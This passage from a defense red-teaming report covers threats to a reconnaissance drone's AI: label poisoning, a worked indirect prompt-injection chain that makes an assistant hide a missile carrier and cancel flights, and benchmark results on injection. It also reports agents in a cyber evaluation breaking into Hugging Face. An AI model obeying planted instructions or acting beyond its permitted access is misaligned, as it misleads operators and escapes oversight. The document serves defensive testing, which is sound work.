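| The contractor retrains the detector and sends it to every drone | None | Poison Training Data |
| A missile carrier passes under a drone, which reports a bus | None | Evade AI Model |

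A planner could write down the whole chain with ATLAS alone, because it borrows its intrusion entries from ATT&CK and so has a name for every step. But ATT&CK is much more useful for the first three steps. Its section on business and government networks held 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE, compared with about 170 techniques and sub-techniques combined in ATLAS in May. ATT&CK also covers 178 hacking groups, so a red team can look up how a particular group steals passwords and copy that instead of inventing its own false login page.

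ATT&CK is little help with the end of the chain. Its entry for the fourth step correctly describes someone altering stored data, but the same description would apply to a changed invoice. It would not lead a tester to ask how many labels the intruder has to change, or whether the retrained detector will still pass its accuracy tests. The team needs ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy for those questions.

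If the drones accept only files with the contractor's digital signature, they will reject a model file that an intruder has swapped in. A detector trained on false labels will pass the check, because the contractor signs it and sends it out as usual. The false labels also stay in the archive, so they can affect later versions even after the contractor has changed the password.

The chain can get past defenders even when each does their job well. Security staff see a known employee logging in and editing labels, which is normal for an annotator. The machine-learning engineers may have a second annotator recheck a sample of the images, but the intruder can wait until the recheck is over before changing labels. A simple defense is to record a cryptographic hash of the labels when the second annotator approves them, then check that the labels still match it just before training. The hash must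 be stored where an annotator's account can't access it.

The red team can test the two halves of the chain separately, as long as someone is responsible for combining the results. One group tries to get a password under the agreed rules. A second group is given a working account as a "white card" and changes labels in a copy of the monthly batch after the recheck. If nobody notices, engineers retrain the detector several times with the changes and several times without them, and measure how often it classifies a missile carrier as a bus.

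The test should also include a late discovery. Three weeks after the label change, the exercise leaders tell the contractor's security staff that someone stole the annotator's password. The staff will presumably reset it. It is more useful to see whether they also tell the people who train the detector, and whether those people can find every label the account changed and withdraw the affected model. A company could follow its usual procedures for a stolen password correctly and still have a corrupted detector flying.

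### How AI-assisted hacking changes the balance

Attackers now use AI in ordinary intrusions. In October 2026, MITRE added AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. These AI-focused additions are making the boundary between the catalogs less clear, because MITRE designed ATT&CK for conventional networks.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose the strategy that achieves the goal with the fewest resources. AI tools can help with much of an intrusion, such as scanning for outdated software, writing a convincing email or adapting an exploit. They can't carry out the physical parts of a deception, such as driving a truck or waiting for fog. If intrusion comes to require fewer resources while physical deception requires about the same, more attackers will probably choose intrusion wherever there is a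 network to attack.

The cost of attacks on models may fall too. The poster for the same work quotes Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, as saying that the expense lies in engineering a tool that can produce a diverse set of attacks without obvious marks in common, not in calculating an adversarial example. AI can also help with that programming. An army could perhaps design a hundred different roof patterns as easily as one, which would make them harder to recognize, though its soldiers would still have to print and attach them.

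Defenders have access to similar tools. The US Army held an exercise with industry in April 2026 on using AI in cyber defense (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). It is hard to say which side gains more, and one breach in a catalog does not show how much faster or cheaper the tools made the intruders' work.

A defense program could measure how much AI tools speed up break-ins on its own systems. Two red teams of similar skill could attempt the same break-in on separate copies of the contractor's network, one with AI tools and one without. If the team with AI tools needs two days and the other needs ten, the program has a reason to move some of its budget to network defense. A single comparison would prove little because one team may be better, so the teams should then swap conditions and attack a second network of similar difficulty.

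### Dividing the effort by type of system

How testers should divide their effort between conventional intrusion and attacks on the model depends on how an enemy could reach the system. A targeting platform like Maven, which gathers data from many sources, is at one extreme. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), an officer describes an exercise in Morocco in which staff hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield made a decision in three minutes that might once have taken two or three hours. A false entry in such a platform could affect many decisions, and people working at that speed have little time to question it. Testers of such a platform should focus mostly on accounts, software and data feeds.

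A weapon at the other extreme recognizes targets by itself and has no data link. The enemy can still show it false targets or capture it.

| Type of system | Where most of the effort should go | What the team should still test |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting platform in an operations center | Accounts, software flaws and connections to data sources | Decoys and false reports that enter through legitimate feeds |
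| Drone with a data link and regular updates | An even division between physical deception and intrusion | Chains that combine the two |
| Weapon with no data link | Camouflage, decoys and captured hardware | Maintenance computers and the supplier's network |
| Contractor's training system | Accounts, label changes and the software library supply chain | Staged scenes that arrive in real footage |

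For the reconnaissance drone, a team with 20 tester-weeks might spend seven on concealment, decoys and patterns, and seven on the contractor's network, the ground station and the update server. It could spend another four on the label chain and two on a captured drone. These figures are a starting point, and the program should adjust them using its own ranking of attacks by likelihood and consequence.

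Physical tests deserve a share that large because the truck crew is the most likely attacker and needs no computer. Intrusion deserves as much because one success could affect every drone. The weeks should also be movable. If the network group gets a working password on its first morning, it would do better to spend the rest of the month finding out what an attacker could do to the detector with that password than collecting more passwords.

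## Language models and agents

None of those 20 tester-weeks is set aside for the drone's language-model assistant, which so far reads only the detector's labels and scores. If the contractor upgraded it to read reports, messages or images, a hostile document could change what the analyst learns, even if the detector worked perfectly and nobody broke into the network.

### Instructions and data in one channel

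Most software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes. A spreadsheet program doesn't delete files if someone types "delete all files" into a cell. A language model receives a single sequence of text containing the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents the software has added. Developers train models to prioritize the rules over the documents, but this is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.

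This kind of attack is a prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the model's input, as an intruder using the analyst's account could. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. ATLAS lists both, along with a triggered form that waits for a later event. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for instructions from a third party, and calls it a jailbreak when users themselves try to get around a model's safeguards. A contract for prompt injection testing should therefore specify whose text the testers may control.

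Many assistants also search a store of documents, such as old intelligence reports, and add the closest matches to the model's input. Some save notes for later sessions. An attacker who plants a false document or note can influence every later answer that draws on it, without having to retrain the model.

An agent is a language model that can use tools. The model chooses an action, such as sending a message or running a program. Software carries out the action, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. An attacker who controls part of what the agent reads may be able to misuse any tool the agent has permission to use, without finding a flaw in the tool.

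### An injection in the analyst's assistant

Suppose the upgraded assistant reads translated posts from local message channels, which often mention roadblocks and troop movements. It can also save notes about each district and request or cancel repeat flights. An enemy who guessed this could attack in six steps:

1. The enemy posts a notice about repairs on a certain road. Part of the notice reads like a reporting rule, under which vehicles on that road are repair crews and need no mention.
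2. The ground station collects the post with hundreds of others, and the software adds it to the assistant's input.
3. A missile carrier drives down the road, and the detector labels it correctly.
4. The assistant applies the enemy's rule and leaves the carrier out of the summary.
5. It cancels the repeat flight and saves a note that vehicles on the road are repair crews.
6. The analyst reads a normal-looking summary. The note can have the same effect the next day, even if the enemy has deleted the post.

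Attackers in a public competition have already tried to make AI assistants hide information from their users. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Instructions in a fake marketing message make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user sees an ordinary summary with no sign of the attack.

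A request to leave out a repair truck looks harmless, so a model may be more likely to follow it. Kurakin and colleagues argue that a model may refuse a malicious instruction only because it detects the harm, and would still follow a harmless one from the same document. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants a harmless but unrelated action. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model record someone's vital signs. A red team testing the drone's assistant should include harmless-looking instructions too, since a model trained to detect fraud and theft may not flag a notice about road repairs.

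The contractor could block the fourth step with ordinary software that lists every detected missile carrier below the summary, whatever the assistant writes. Protecting the tools is harder. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes information-flow control, which labels all the data an agent processes and uses the labels to decide whether an action is safe. A strict version would stop the attack by preventing the assistant from canceling a flight after reading a local post, but it would also prevent cancellations for good reasons learned from the same channels.

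### Agent entries in ATLAS

MITRE made its first large addition of agent techniques in September 2025. Zenity, a security company that helped write them, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques. They include poisoning an agent's memory or a single conversation, changing its configuration, stealing passwords from it, and using its tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed an older entry, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name is more accurate because an attacker can misuse a tool that is working as designed.

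For the repair notice, a planner could combine the entries for indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool invocation. None of the September titles describes the most damaging result, a summary that omits a missile carrier, so the team would have to write that success criterion itself.

More entries followed in 2026. A third-party summary of MITRE's February release lists Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host, in which an attacker uses an agent's tools to break out of the isolated environment where the agent runs. Zenity describes further additions about agents built into web browsers.

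That month MITRE (2026) also published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer without continuous supervision. The investigation covers four cases, all the work of security researchers.

| Date | What the researchers found or demonstrated |
|---|---|
| January 25 | Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet, giving access to stored passwords and, through the chat window, full control of the agent's container |
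| January 26 | An add-on with a hidden malicious prompt could run code on users' computers, and reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour |
| February 1 | One click on a malicious link let an attacker change the agent's settings and take over the computer |
| February 3 | Instructions in a web page made the agent run a script, which added lasting instructions that let the attacker send it new commands |

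MITRE's report is dated February 9, six days after the last case, and is probably the rapid-response report that Cunningham and Dotter mention. Because the report was produced so quickly, it lists the mitigation for three of the techniques only as still under investigation. It also calls seven techniques unique to OpenClaw, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that all the techniques in the report were already demonstrated or realized elsewhere.

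The finding about memory is the most useful for the drone. OpenClaw stores web pages, user commands and the output of add-ons the same way, with no trust levels or expiration dates. If the drone's assistant did the same, its note about repair crews would look just like a note from the analyst. The red team should check whether each note records its source, and whether staff who find a false post can also find the notes that came from it.

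### NIST and OWASP

NIST's taxonomy treats indirect prompt injection as a separate kind of attack on generative models but covers agents only briefly. NIST has since asked the public for information on the subject, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote their paper in response.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit best known for its list of common website weaknesses, publishes one list of risks for language-model applications and another, from 2026, for agents. ATLAS describes what attackers do, whereas the OWASP lists describe what can go wrong and how developers can prevent it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the agent list recommends giving each tool as few permissions as possible, checking what goes into memory, and authenticating messages between agents. A red team could test each of these safeguards by trying to defeat it.

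According to the third-party summary of MITRE's releases, ATLAS now maps to all ten categories in OWASP's agent list. This alone is weak evidence of thorough coverage, because a single related technique might be enough to count a category as mapped.

### Sixteen frameworks compared

Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks in more detail, including ATLAS and several from the Department of Defense, with a focus on systems in which several agents work together. They wrote an 86-chapter description of such systems, then used generative AI to suggest about 1,700 possible threats. A specialist with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems reviewed these, and the final list groups the threats into 193 items in nine categories. Each framework received a score for each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework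 covers an item if it scores at least 2.

| Framework | Items covered | Items with a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent list | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| The Department of Defense's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

The Defense Innovation Unit's responsible-AI guidelines scored lowest, at 6.2 percent. The weakest category on average was non-determinism, where an agent can respond differently to the same input, followed by data leakage. Five items were not covered by any framework, including two about agents that plan by searching through many possible sequences of actions.

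A planner should not choose a catalog by its total score, because non-determinism accounts for 34 of the 193 items and injection for only seven. On injection, ATLAS ties for first with OWASP's list and the Department of Defense toolkit, averaging 2.14 out of 3, so for a team worried about hostile documents it does as well as any of the 16 catalogs.

The study has other weaknesses. Its threats come from reasoning about system designs, and Nguyen and colleagues state that these threats are not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities. They also write in the abstract that no framework covers a majority of any single category. That can't be right if OWASP's list covers 65.3 percent of all items, because a framework that covered at most half of each category would cover at most half of the total.

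### Measured attack success

Many developers test a defense by running a fixed set of known attack prompts against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading this can be. The researchers attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Their automated attacks propose prompts, score the results and revise the most promising attempts. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses by hand.

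Two of the defenses are simple enough to use in the drone's assistant. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model is less likely to lose track of it. Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent, but an automated search designed to defeat the defense raised the rate above 95 percent for both. Nguyen and colleagues still list spotlighting among the useful controls, citing Microsoft experiments in which one version cut the attack success rate from over 50 percent to below 2 percent. A program that relied on such a figure could greatly overestimate its protection against a determined enemy.

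Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources and did not try to measure how much effort each attack needed. Such a search would be feasible for a state but not for a truck crew.

Later tests cover more models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The models included agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. *INFUSE* (2026) reports on a benchmark of indirect injections, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports on injections against models that write compliance documents.

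| Test | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| *INFUSE* | Average across models | 19.6% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
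| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |

These figures are not comparable between tests. The competition counted every attempt, including participants' early drafts, which lowers the rate. The rate also depends on the judging method. In the *INFUSE* tests, a language model classified 19.6 percent of runs as compromised, while an automatic rule classified 15.4 percent that way.

A low average attack success rate can also hide a weak spot. Four kinds of attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 only 0 to 5 percent of the time, but its average was 10.7 percent, so at least one other kind must have succeeded much more often.

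The last three models in the table are small and several years old, but they are relevant to defense because a ground station without an internet connection needs a model that runs on local computers, possibly a small one with openly available parameters. Kurakin and colleagues also found remarkably low resistance to prompt injection in newer and much larger open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A defense program that moves its assistant from a commercial service to its own computers may protect its data better but make prompt injection easier.

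Even a 0.5 percent success rate may be enough for an enemy that can try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 percent chance of working, an enemy that planted 200 different notices would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because the contestants, unlike the enemy, could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause and saw how the model responded. But Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. An enemy could practice such strategies on whatever models it can buy.

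### Why a fixed set of prompts ages

According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks from early benchmarks no longer worked on new frontier models by mid-2025. If developers train a model on published prompts, it may resist those prompts but not new ones. Models also change every few months, so wording that exploits one version may fail on the next, while a different wording succeeds.

Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, deals with this by repeating the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. Even human attackers may be succeeding less often. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

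Their own experiments show that a good score on public tests does not mean the problem is solved. They set up teams of AI agents to search for injections, gave each team a strategy, and let the agents share notes and see the best attempts so far. An attack counted as a success only if the target model used the right tool with almost exactly the right inputs. The strongest attackers still reliably fooled models that had done well on public tests, although the Gemini models ran without the extra protections that Google puts around them. Every target became noticeably less resistant when the attacking agents used a more capable model.

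A test result can go out of date even if the drone's assistant never changes, because the enemy's tools improve. The test record should list the attacking model and the date as well as the assistant's version.

Red teams may struggle to get strong attack tools. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers do not release their tools, for fear of misuse, and that the only reproducible open-source tool they found had very little success even against older models. A defense program may have to build its own tools or ask another part of the government for them. The UK and US government AI institutes would be a sensible place to start, since they have the full set of attacks from Dziemian and colleagues.

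Old prompts can still show whether an update has reopened a known weakness. The drone team could run a few hundred automatically after every change to the assistant. This takes little staff time, so testers could spend their hours on new attacks.

### Defense use and the rules for testing

The Department of Defense already uses language models for work with far greater consequences than the drone's summaries, such as US Central Command's use of Claude for targeting. A platform like Maven is also more exposed to indirect injection than the drone assistant, because it combines many sources and any source that contains text could contain instructions.

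The operational-test manual excludes generative AI, so the cyber test manual is the only binding one that covers the assistant. Planners can cite its rules on threat actors' techniques and on the enemy's most dangerous courses of action to justify testing the assistant against prompt injection, including kinds that no enemy has yet used.

The department's most specific guidance appears to be the *Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit*, which its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published in December 2024. Nguyen and colleagues rate it best of the 16 frameworks for both the development and operation of agents. The toolkit divides a project into seven stages with checkpoints, and requires security testing and checks for poisoned data. It also names software to use, including Garak, a scanner that runs many known kinds of attack prompt against a model. Garak is a good way to start,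 but a defense program that ran it only once would rely largely on published attacks, which has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues demonstrated.

The department's cybersecurity tailoring guide for AI maps ATLAS threats to the security controls that programs must consider. Nguyen and colleagues found that the July 2025 version draws on older attacks on machine learning and offers no applicable control for prompt injection from web content. MITRE published its first large set of agent techniques two months later. A program that selected its controls from the guide and tested only those controls would neither guard against the repair notice nor test for it.

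The department's responsible-AI strategy, updated in October 2024, calls for test tools that can detect attacks on AI systems and notify operators. Testers could apply this to the drone's assistant by measuring how often the analyst receives a warning when a summary depends on a planted notice.

### Failures with no attacker

An agent can also do damage without hostile instructions. OWASP's list for language-model applications includes "excessive agency", the risk of giving an agent too much authority, such as permission to delete records without oversight. The drone's assistant might cancel flights to save battery life. If someone asked it to keep the summaries short, it might also remove detections it classifies as duplicates.

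A much larger failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation was scored. The security company HiddenLayer found two public code repositories that had served as a drop point during the intrusion and recovered 510 files and other objects from them. These included stolen files and four systems for sending commands to compromised computers, and a human intruder could have left much the same evidence.

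That similarity is a reason to include such failures in adversary catalogs. Defenders must detect and stop the same actions whoever started them, and many of the safeguards are the same, such as requiring a person to approve destructive actions. The catalogs would still need new entries. In a study of attackers who use AI, Anthropic matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK categories, but found no entries for an agent that runs a whole attack and changes course without human direction. MITRE's October 2026 additions to ATT&CK may fill part of that gap.

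It still seems better to keep these failures in a separate list. Each ATLAS technique serves an attacker's goal, and planners select techniques by asking which enemy could use them, but no enemy is involved when an agent is simply trying to finish its task. The likelihood of such a failure depends on the agent's permissions, its instructions and the obstacles it meets, so intelligence about enemy armies would not help to estimate it. Safety engineers already keep lists of hazards that need no enemy, and excessive agency belongs there. MITRE could still publish incidents like the one at Hugging Face as case studies, because a real attacker could copy the steps.

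The red team should test both kinds of failure together, because the baseline runs for an injection test can also reveal failures that happen without an injection. Suppose the assistant omits a missile carrier from 9 of 100 summaries when the team has planted a repair notice, and from 4 of 100 when it hasn't. The difference may be due to chance, but the four omissions without a notice matter either way, because they would hide missile carriers from the analyst even if the enemy did nothing.

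## Ranking attacks by likelihood and consequence

The proposed split of 20 tester-weeks was only a starting point, and a catalog is little help in improving it. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy list techniques without weighting them for a particular mission, and the Department of Defense does not weight the five kinds of attack it requires in live-fire testing. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who consider ATLAS a strong source of threat intelligence but not a scoring system. The drone's planners therefore have to estimate for themselves how likely each attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do.

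### Scoring three attacks on the drone

The simplest score multiplies three estimates:

$$R=P(\text{access})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{access})\times C$$

The risk, $R$, is the product of three factors. The first is the chance that, within a stated period, the enemy tries the attack and gets into a position to carry it out. The second is the chance that the attack then works. The third, $C$, is the consequence, measured here as the percentage of the drones' mission that the attack would ruin. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, calls the result expected mission loss. For example, a 10 percent chance of losing half the mission is an expected loss of 5 percent.

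The figures below are invented. They cover a three-month campaign by a unit with 23 drones.

| Attack | Chance of access | Chance of success given access | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the retraining data | 0.1 | 0.7 | 100 | 7 |
| The enemy extracts the model from a captured drone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20 | 6 |
| A printed patch hides a missile carrier | 0.6 | 0.2 | 30 | 3.6 |

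The retraining attack comes first because it could ruin the whole mission, even though it is the least likely to happen. But its chance of access is also the hardest number to estimate. The planners could build it up from the ways an intruder might get in, using what Bryant calls a probabilistic attack tree. Suppose the chance of a stolen password is 5 percent, of a software flaw 3 percent and of a bribed annotator 2 percent. Any one of these is enough, so if they are independent, the total is

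$$1-(1-0.05)(1-0.03)(1-0.02)\approx 0.097$$

or about 0.1. If an attack needs several steps to succeed, the planners multiply their probabilities instead.

If the team then learns that the contractor requires a physical security key for every login and has already fixed the flaw, it lowers the first two estimates to 0.5 percent each, and the total estimate for access falls to about 3 percent. The risk from altered retraining data is then 0.03 × 0.7 × 100 = 2.1, which moves it from first place to last. Extraction would rank first at any access estimate below about 8.6 percent, and few experts could distinguish an 8 percent chance of access from a 10 percent chance.

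### Ranges and sensitivity analysis

A ranking this fragile should not decide the test budget by itself. It is better to give each doubtful estimate a range and see how much the result changes. In the table, only the least certain factor for each attack varies.

| Attack | Uncertain factor | Range | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered retraining data | Access | 0.03 to 0.2 | 2.1 to 14 |
| Extraction after capture | Success | 0.3 to 0.8 | 3 to 8 |
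| Printed patch | Success | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 9 |

Any of the three attacks could rank first or last. If every value in a range is equally likely and the ranges are independent, altered retraining data ranks first about 64 percent of the time, and each of the others about 18 percent. That would justify giving the retraining attack the largest share of the effort, but it would not justify dropping the other two.

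The analysis also shows which facts are worth finding out. When risk is a simple product of factors, a 10 percent change in any factor changes the risk by 10 percent, so the factor with the widest range deserves attention first. In an attack tree, some branches affect the risk more than others. In the original tree for the retraining data, eliminating password theft would cut the chance of access from about 10 percent to 5, while eliminating bribery would cut it only to 8. Bryant applies the same kind of sensitivity analysis to his own hypothetical drone and finds that adding protection would be most useful in the ground station's network.

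Planners also have to state the period and the number of drones. At the capture rate assumed earlier, 1 percent per drone per month, a unit with 23 drones has about a 50 percent chance of losing a usable one in three months. The full fleet of 200 is almost certain to lose one in that time. The risk from extraction would then double to about 12, but planners would have to redo the other two estimates for the full fleet before comparing all three.

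The three attacks are not independent either, since an enemy with the model can design better patches. Suppose a patch succeeds 50 percent of the time when the enemy has the model and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The chance that the enemy gets the model is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, so the average success rate for patches is 29 percent and their risk is 5.2 instead of 3.6. The planners should then leave the harm from better patches out of the extraction score, or they will count it twice.

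### Formal methods

Planners can also use more formal methods. All of those in the table except STRIDE-AI produce priorities or scores.

| Method | What planners put in | What they get out |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-based risk assessment | The mission, its environment and the expected threats | Critical vulnerabilities, and priorities for testing, design and tactics |
| Cyber tabletop | The system's critical functions, its entry points and its likely attackers | Possible attacks plotted by likelihood and mission impact |
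| MIL-STD-882E | A severity and a probability for each hazard | One of four risk levels |
| STRIDE-AI | The parts of a machine-learning system | A list of threats without scores |
| CORTEX | Public incident counts, an impact rating and five ratings of the system and its setting | A score between 0 and 1 |

### Mission-based risk assessment and tabletops

The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024) requires a mission-based risk assessment in test planning. The assessment must cover enemy forces, terrain, climate, and threats unique to a system's AI components. Planners may use statistical models, simulations, expert judgment or scenarios. The manual prescribes no formula, so two programs could meet the requirement with very different calculations.

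*Mission Based Risk Assessment*, a briefing by Brunton and Saunders for the Pentagon's weapons testing office, describes a method that starts with the losses planners cannot accept, such as a missile carrier reaching its firing position unreported. The planners then model who or what controls each part of the mission and look for actions that could lead to the loss. For the drone, one such action is canceling a repeat flight because the summary showed an empty road. After identifying such actions, the planners trace the attacks that could cause them and evaluate those attacks with war games or simulations.

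Brunton and Saunders also show that scoring attacks separately can mislead. In their example, an energy weapon warms an aircraft's skin without damaging it, a heat-seeking missile would probably fail to lock on, and a cyber or electronic attack delays the aircraft's internal communications by a second. Each attack is a low risk alone, but the hot spot and the delay together could let the missile hit.

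Something similar could happen to the drone's detector, which has a detection threshold of 0.5. A weak patch alone lowers its confidence from 0.9 to about 0.67, and haze alone lowers it to 0.63, so neither hides a truck. If the effects multiply, a patched truck in haze scores about 0.47 and goes undetected. A team that had dismissed the patch as too weak and the haze as ordinary weather would have missed the combined effect.

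A cyber tabletop is a cheaper kind of war game. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes three teams. One plans and carries out a realistic mission on paper, another tries to stop it with cyberattacks, and the third leads the exercise. Afterward, the participants hold three working meetings to analyze the attacks, estimate their likelihood and mission impact, and suggest fixes. They can plot likelihood against impact on a five-by-five grid.

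According to the Department of War, tabletops cost less than other methods of mission-based cyber risk assessment and are highly effective for deciding what a cyber test should cover. The exercise has no steps for identifying entry points, critical functions or threats, so systems engineers have to help supply that information beforehand. The guide mainly covers attacks through cyberspace, including radio links, but it allows planners to adapt the exercise. The drone's planners would have to do so by letting the opposing team use paint, decoys and fog. Because nobody attacks the real system, the resulting likelihoods are still the participants' judgments.

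### The MIL-STD-882E matrix

MIL-STD-882E is the Department of Defense's standard for system safety. Engineers assign each hazard a severity, based on injuries, environmental damage and financial loss, and a probability over the life of the system. They then look up the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
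| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. The procedure is clear, and safety engineers already know it. But the standard covers accidents. An enemy who finds one attack blocked will try another, so, unlike with accidents, defending against one attack can make others more likely.

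The probability bands are also too coarse to rank the attacks on the drone. In the standard's suggested numerical scale, a chance of at least 10 percent is Frequent, and 1 to 10 percent is Probable. Multiplying access by success gives 30 percent for extraction, 12 percent for the patch and 7 percent for the altered data. All three fall into the top two rows, which assign the same risk levels, so only severity can separate them. Lowering access to the retraining data from 0.1 to 0.03 moved that attack from first to last, but the matrix would not show the change because the new probability, 2.1 percent, is in the same row.

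Engineers assess software risk differently because the chance of software failure is hard to estimate from past data. They combine the severity of the possible consequences with how much control the software has, and the result determines how thoroughly they must analyze and test it. A detector that only informs an analyst would therefore usually need less scrutiny than one that aims a weapon. This method could help set the overall amount of testing, but it would not show which attack to try first.

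### Objections to risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against such grids in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. It can put very different risks in the same cell and even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

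A risk matrix can give the higher score to the attack with the smaller expected loss. Suppose a matrix has five equal bands for probability and five for loss, and planners multiply the band numbers. An attack with a 39 percent chance of causing a 39-point loss falls in the second band on both scales and scores 4. An attack with a 41 percent chance of causing a 21-point loss falls in the third band for probability and the second for loss, so it scores 6. But the first attack has an expected loss of 15.2 points, and the second only 8.6.

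Cox's strongest objection is that when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The drone's three attacks follow this pattern, from extraction, which is the most likely and has the smallest consequence, to altering the data, which is the least likely and has the largest. The pattern may be common among attacks, since methods that anyone can use tend to do limited damage.

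Practitioners who still use matrices usually reply that nobody has better numbers. If an engineer knows only that an attack is "unlikely," writing 0.07 adds no information and may make a guess look more reliable than it is. These practitioners also value the discussion that a matrix prompts in a meeting and how quickly a busy official can read the result. Cox recommended caution and a careful explanation of the judgments behind each rating, but did not call for a ban.

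Bryant, who works on the cybersecurity of weapon systems, sides with the critics. He agrees that people are poor at estimating probabilities, but argues that "7 percent" is still more useful than "low" because others can dispute it, combine it with other estimates and check it against a test. Nobody can say whether a prediction of "moderate" was right. To avoid false precision, he proposes giving a range, such as 1 to 15 percent, which also shows how unsure the expert is.

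Bryant has the better argument for choosing among attacks, because the bands hide differences that matter to the choice. But he acknowledges that his method still needs testing on real, complex systems, so nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions. A sensible compromise would be to calculate with ranges and use a matrix only to present the results, printing the numbers in the cells.

### STRIDE-AI and CORTEX

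STRIDE is a method for finding threats to ordinary software, named for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. According to Muhammad and colleagues, Mauri and Damiani extended it to machine-learning systems as STRIDE-AI, which gives analysts a structured way to identify threats but does not score their severity.

For the drone, a planner could check each part of the system against the six categories. In the labeling system, tampering could mean falsified labels, and repudiation could mean that an annotator can deny having changed a label because the system keeps no record. A planner working only from attack techniques might miss the repudiation threat. STRIDE-AI can therefore add attacks to the list, but planners need another method to rank them.

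CORTEX does provide scores. Muhammad and colleagues sorted more than 1,200 incidents, mainly from the AI Incident Database, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group gets a likelihood $L$ from 0 to 5, according to how often it appears in the database, and an impact $I$ of up to 5. They divide the product of the two by its maximum and apply a curve:

$$U=1-e^{-3LI/25}$$

The final score is 35 percent $U$. The other 65 percent comes from ratings of the social setting, legal oversight, technical exposure, deployment environment and remaining risk after safeguards. The paper's example is a general-purpose chatbot:

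| Vulnerability group | Likelihood | Impact | CORTEX score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | 4 | 5 | 0.756 |
| Adversarial input attacks | 2 | 4 | 0.653 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 3 | 0.617 |
| Feedback loop abuse | 0 | 4 | 0.438 |

Feedback loop abuse, in the last row, has a likelihood of zero but still scores 0.438, because the five other ratings add that much to every group's score. Scores in the example can only range from 0.438 to 0.77, so no group can reach the "critical" tier, which starts at 0.85, or the "minimal" tier, which ends at 0.30. Harsher ratings for a weapon would raise every score equally and leave the order unchanged, unless planners rated each vulnerability separately.

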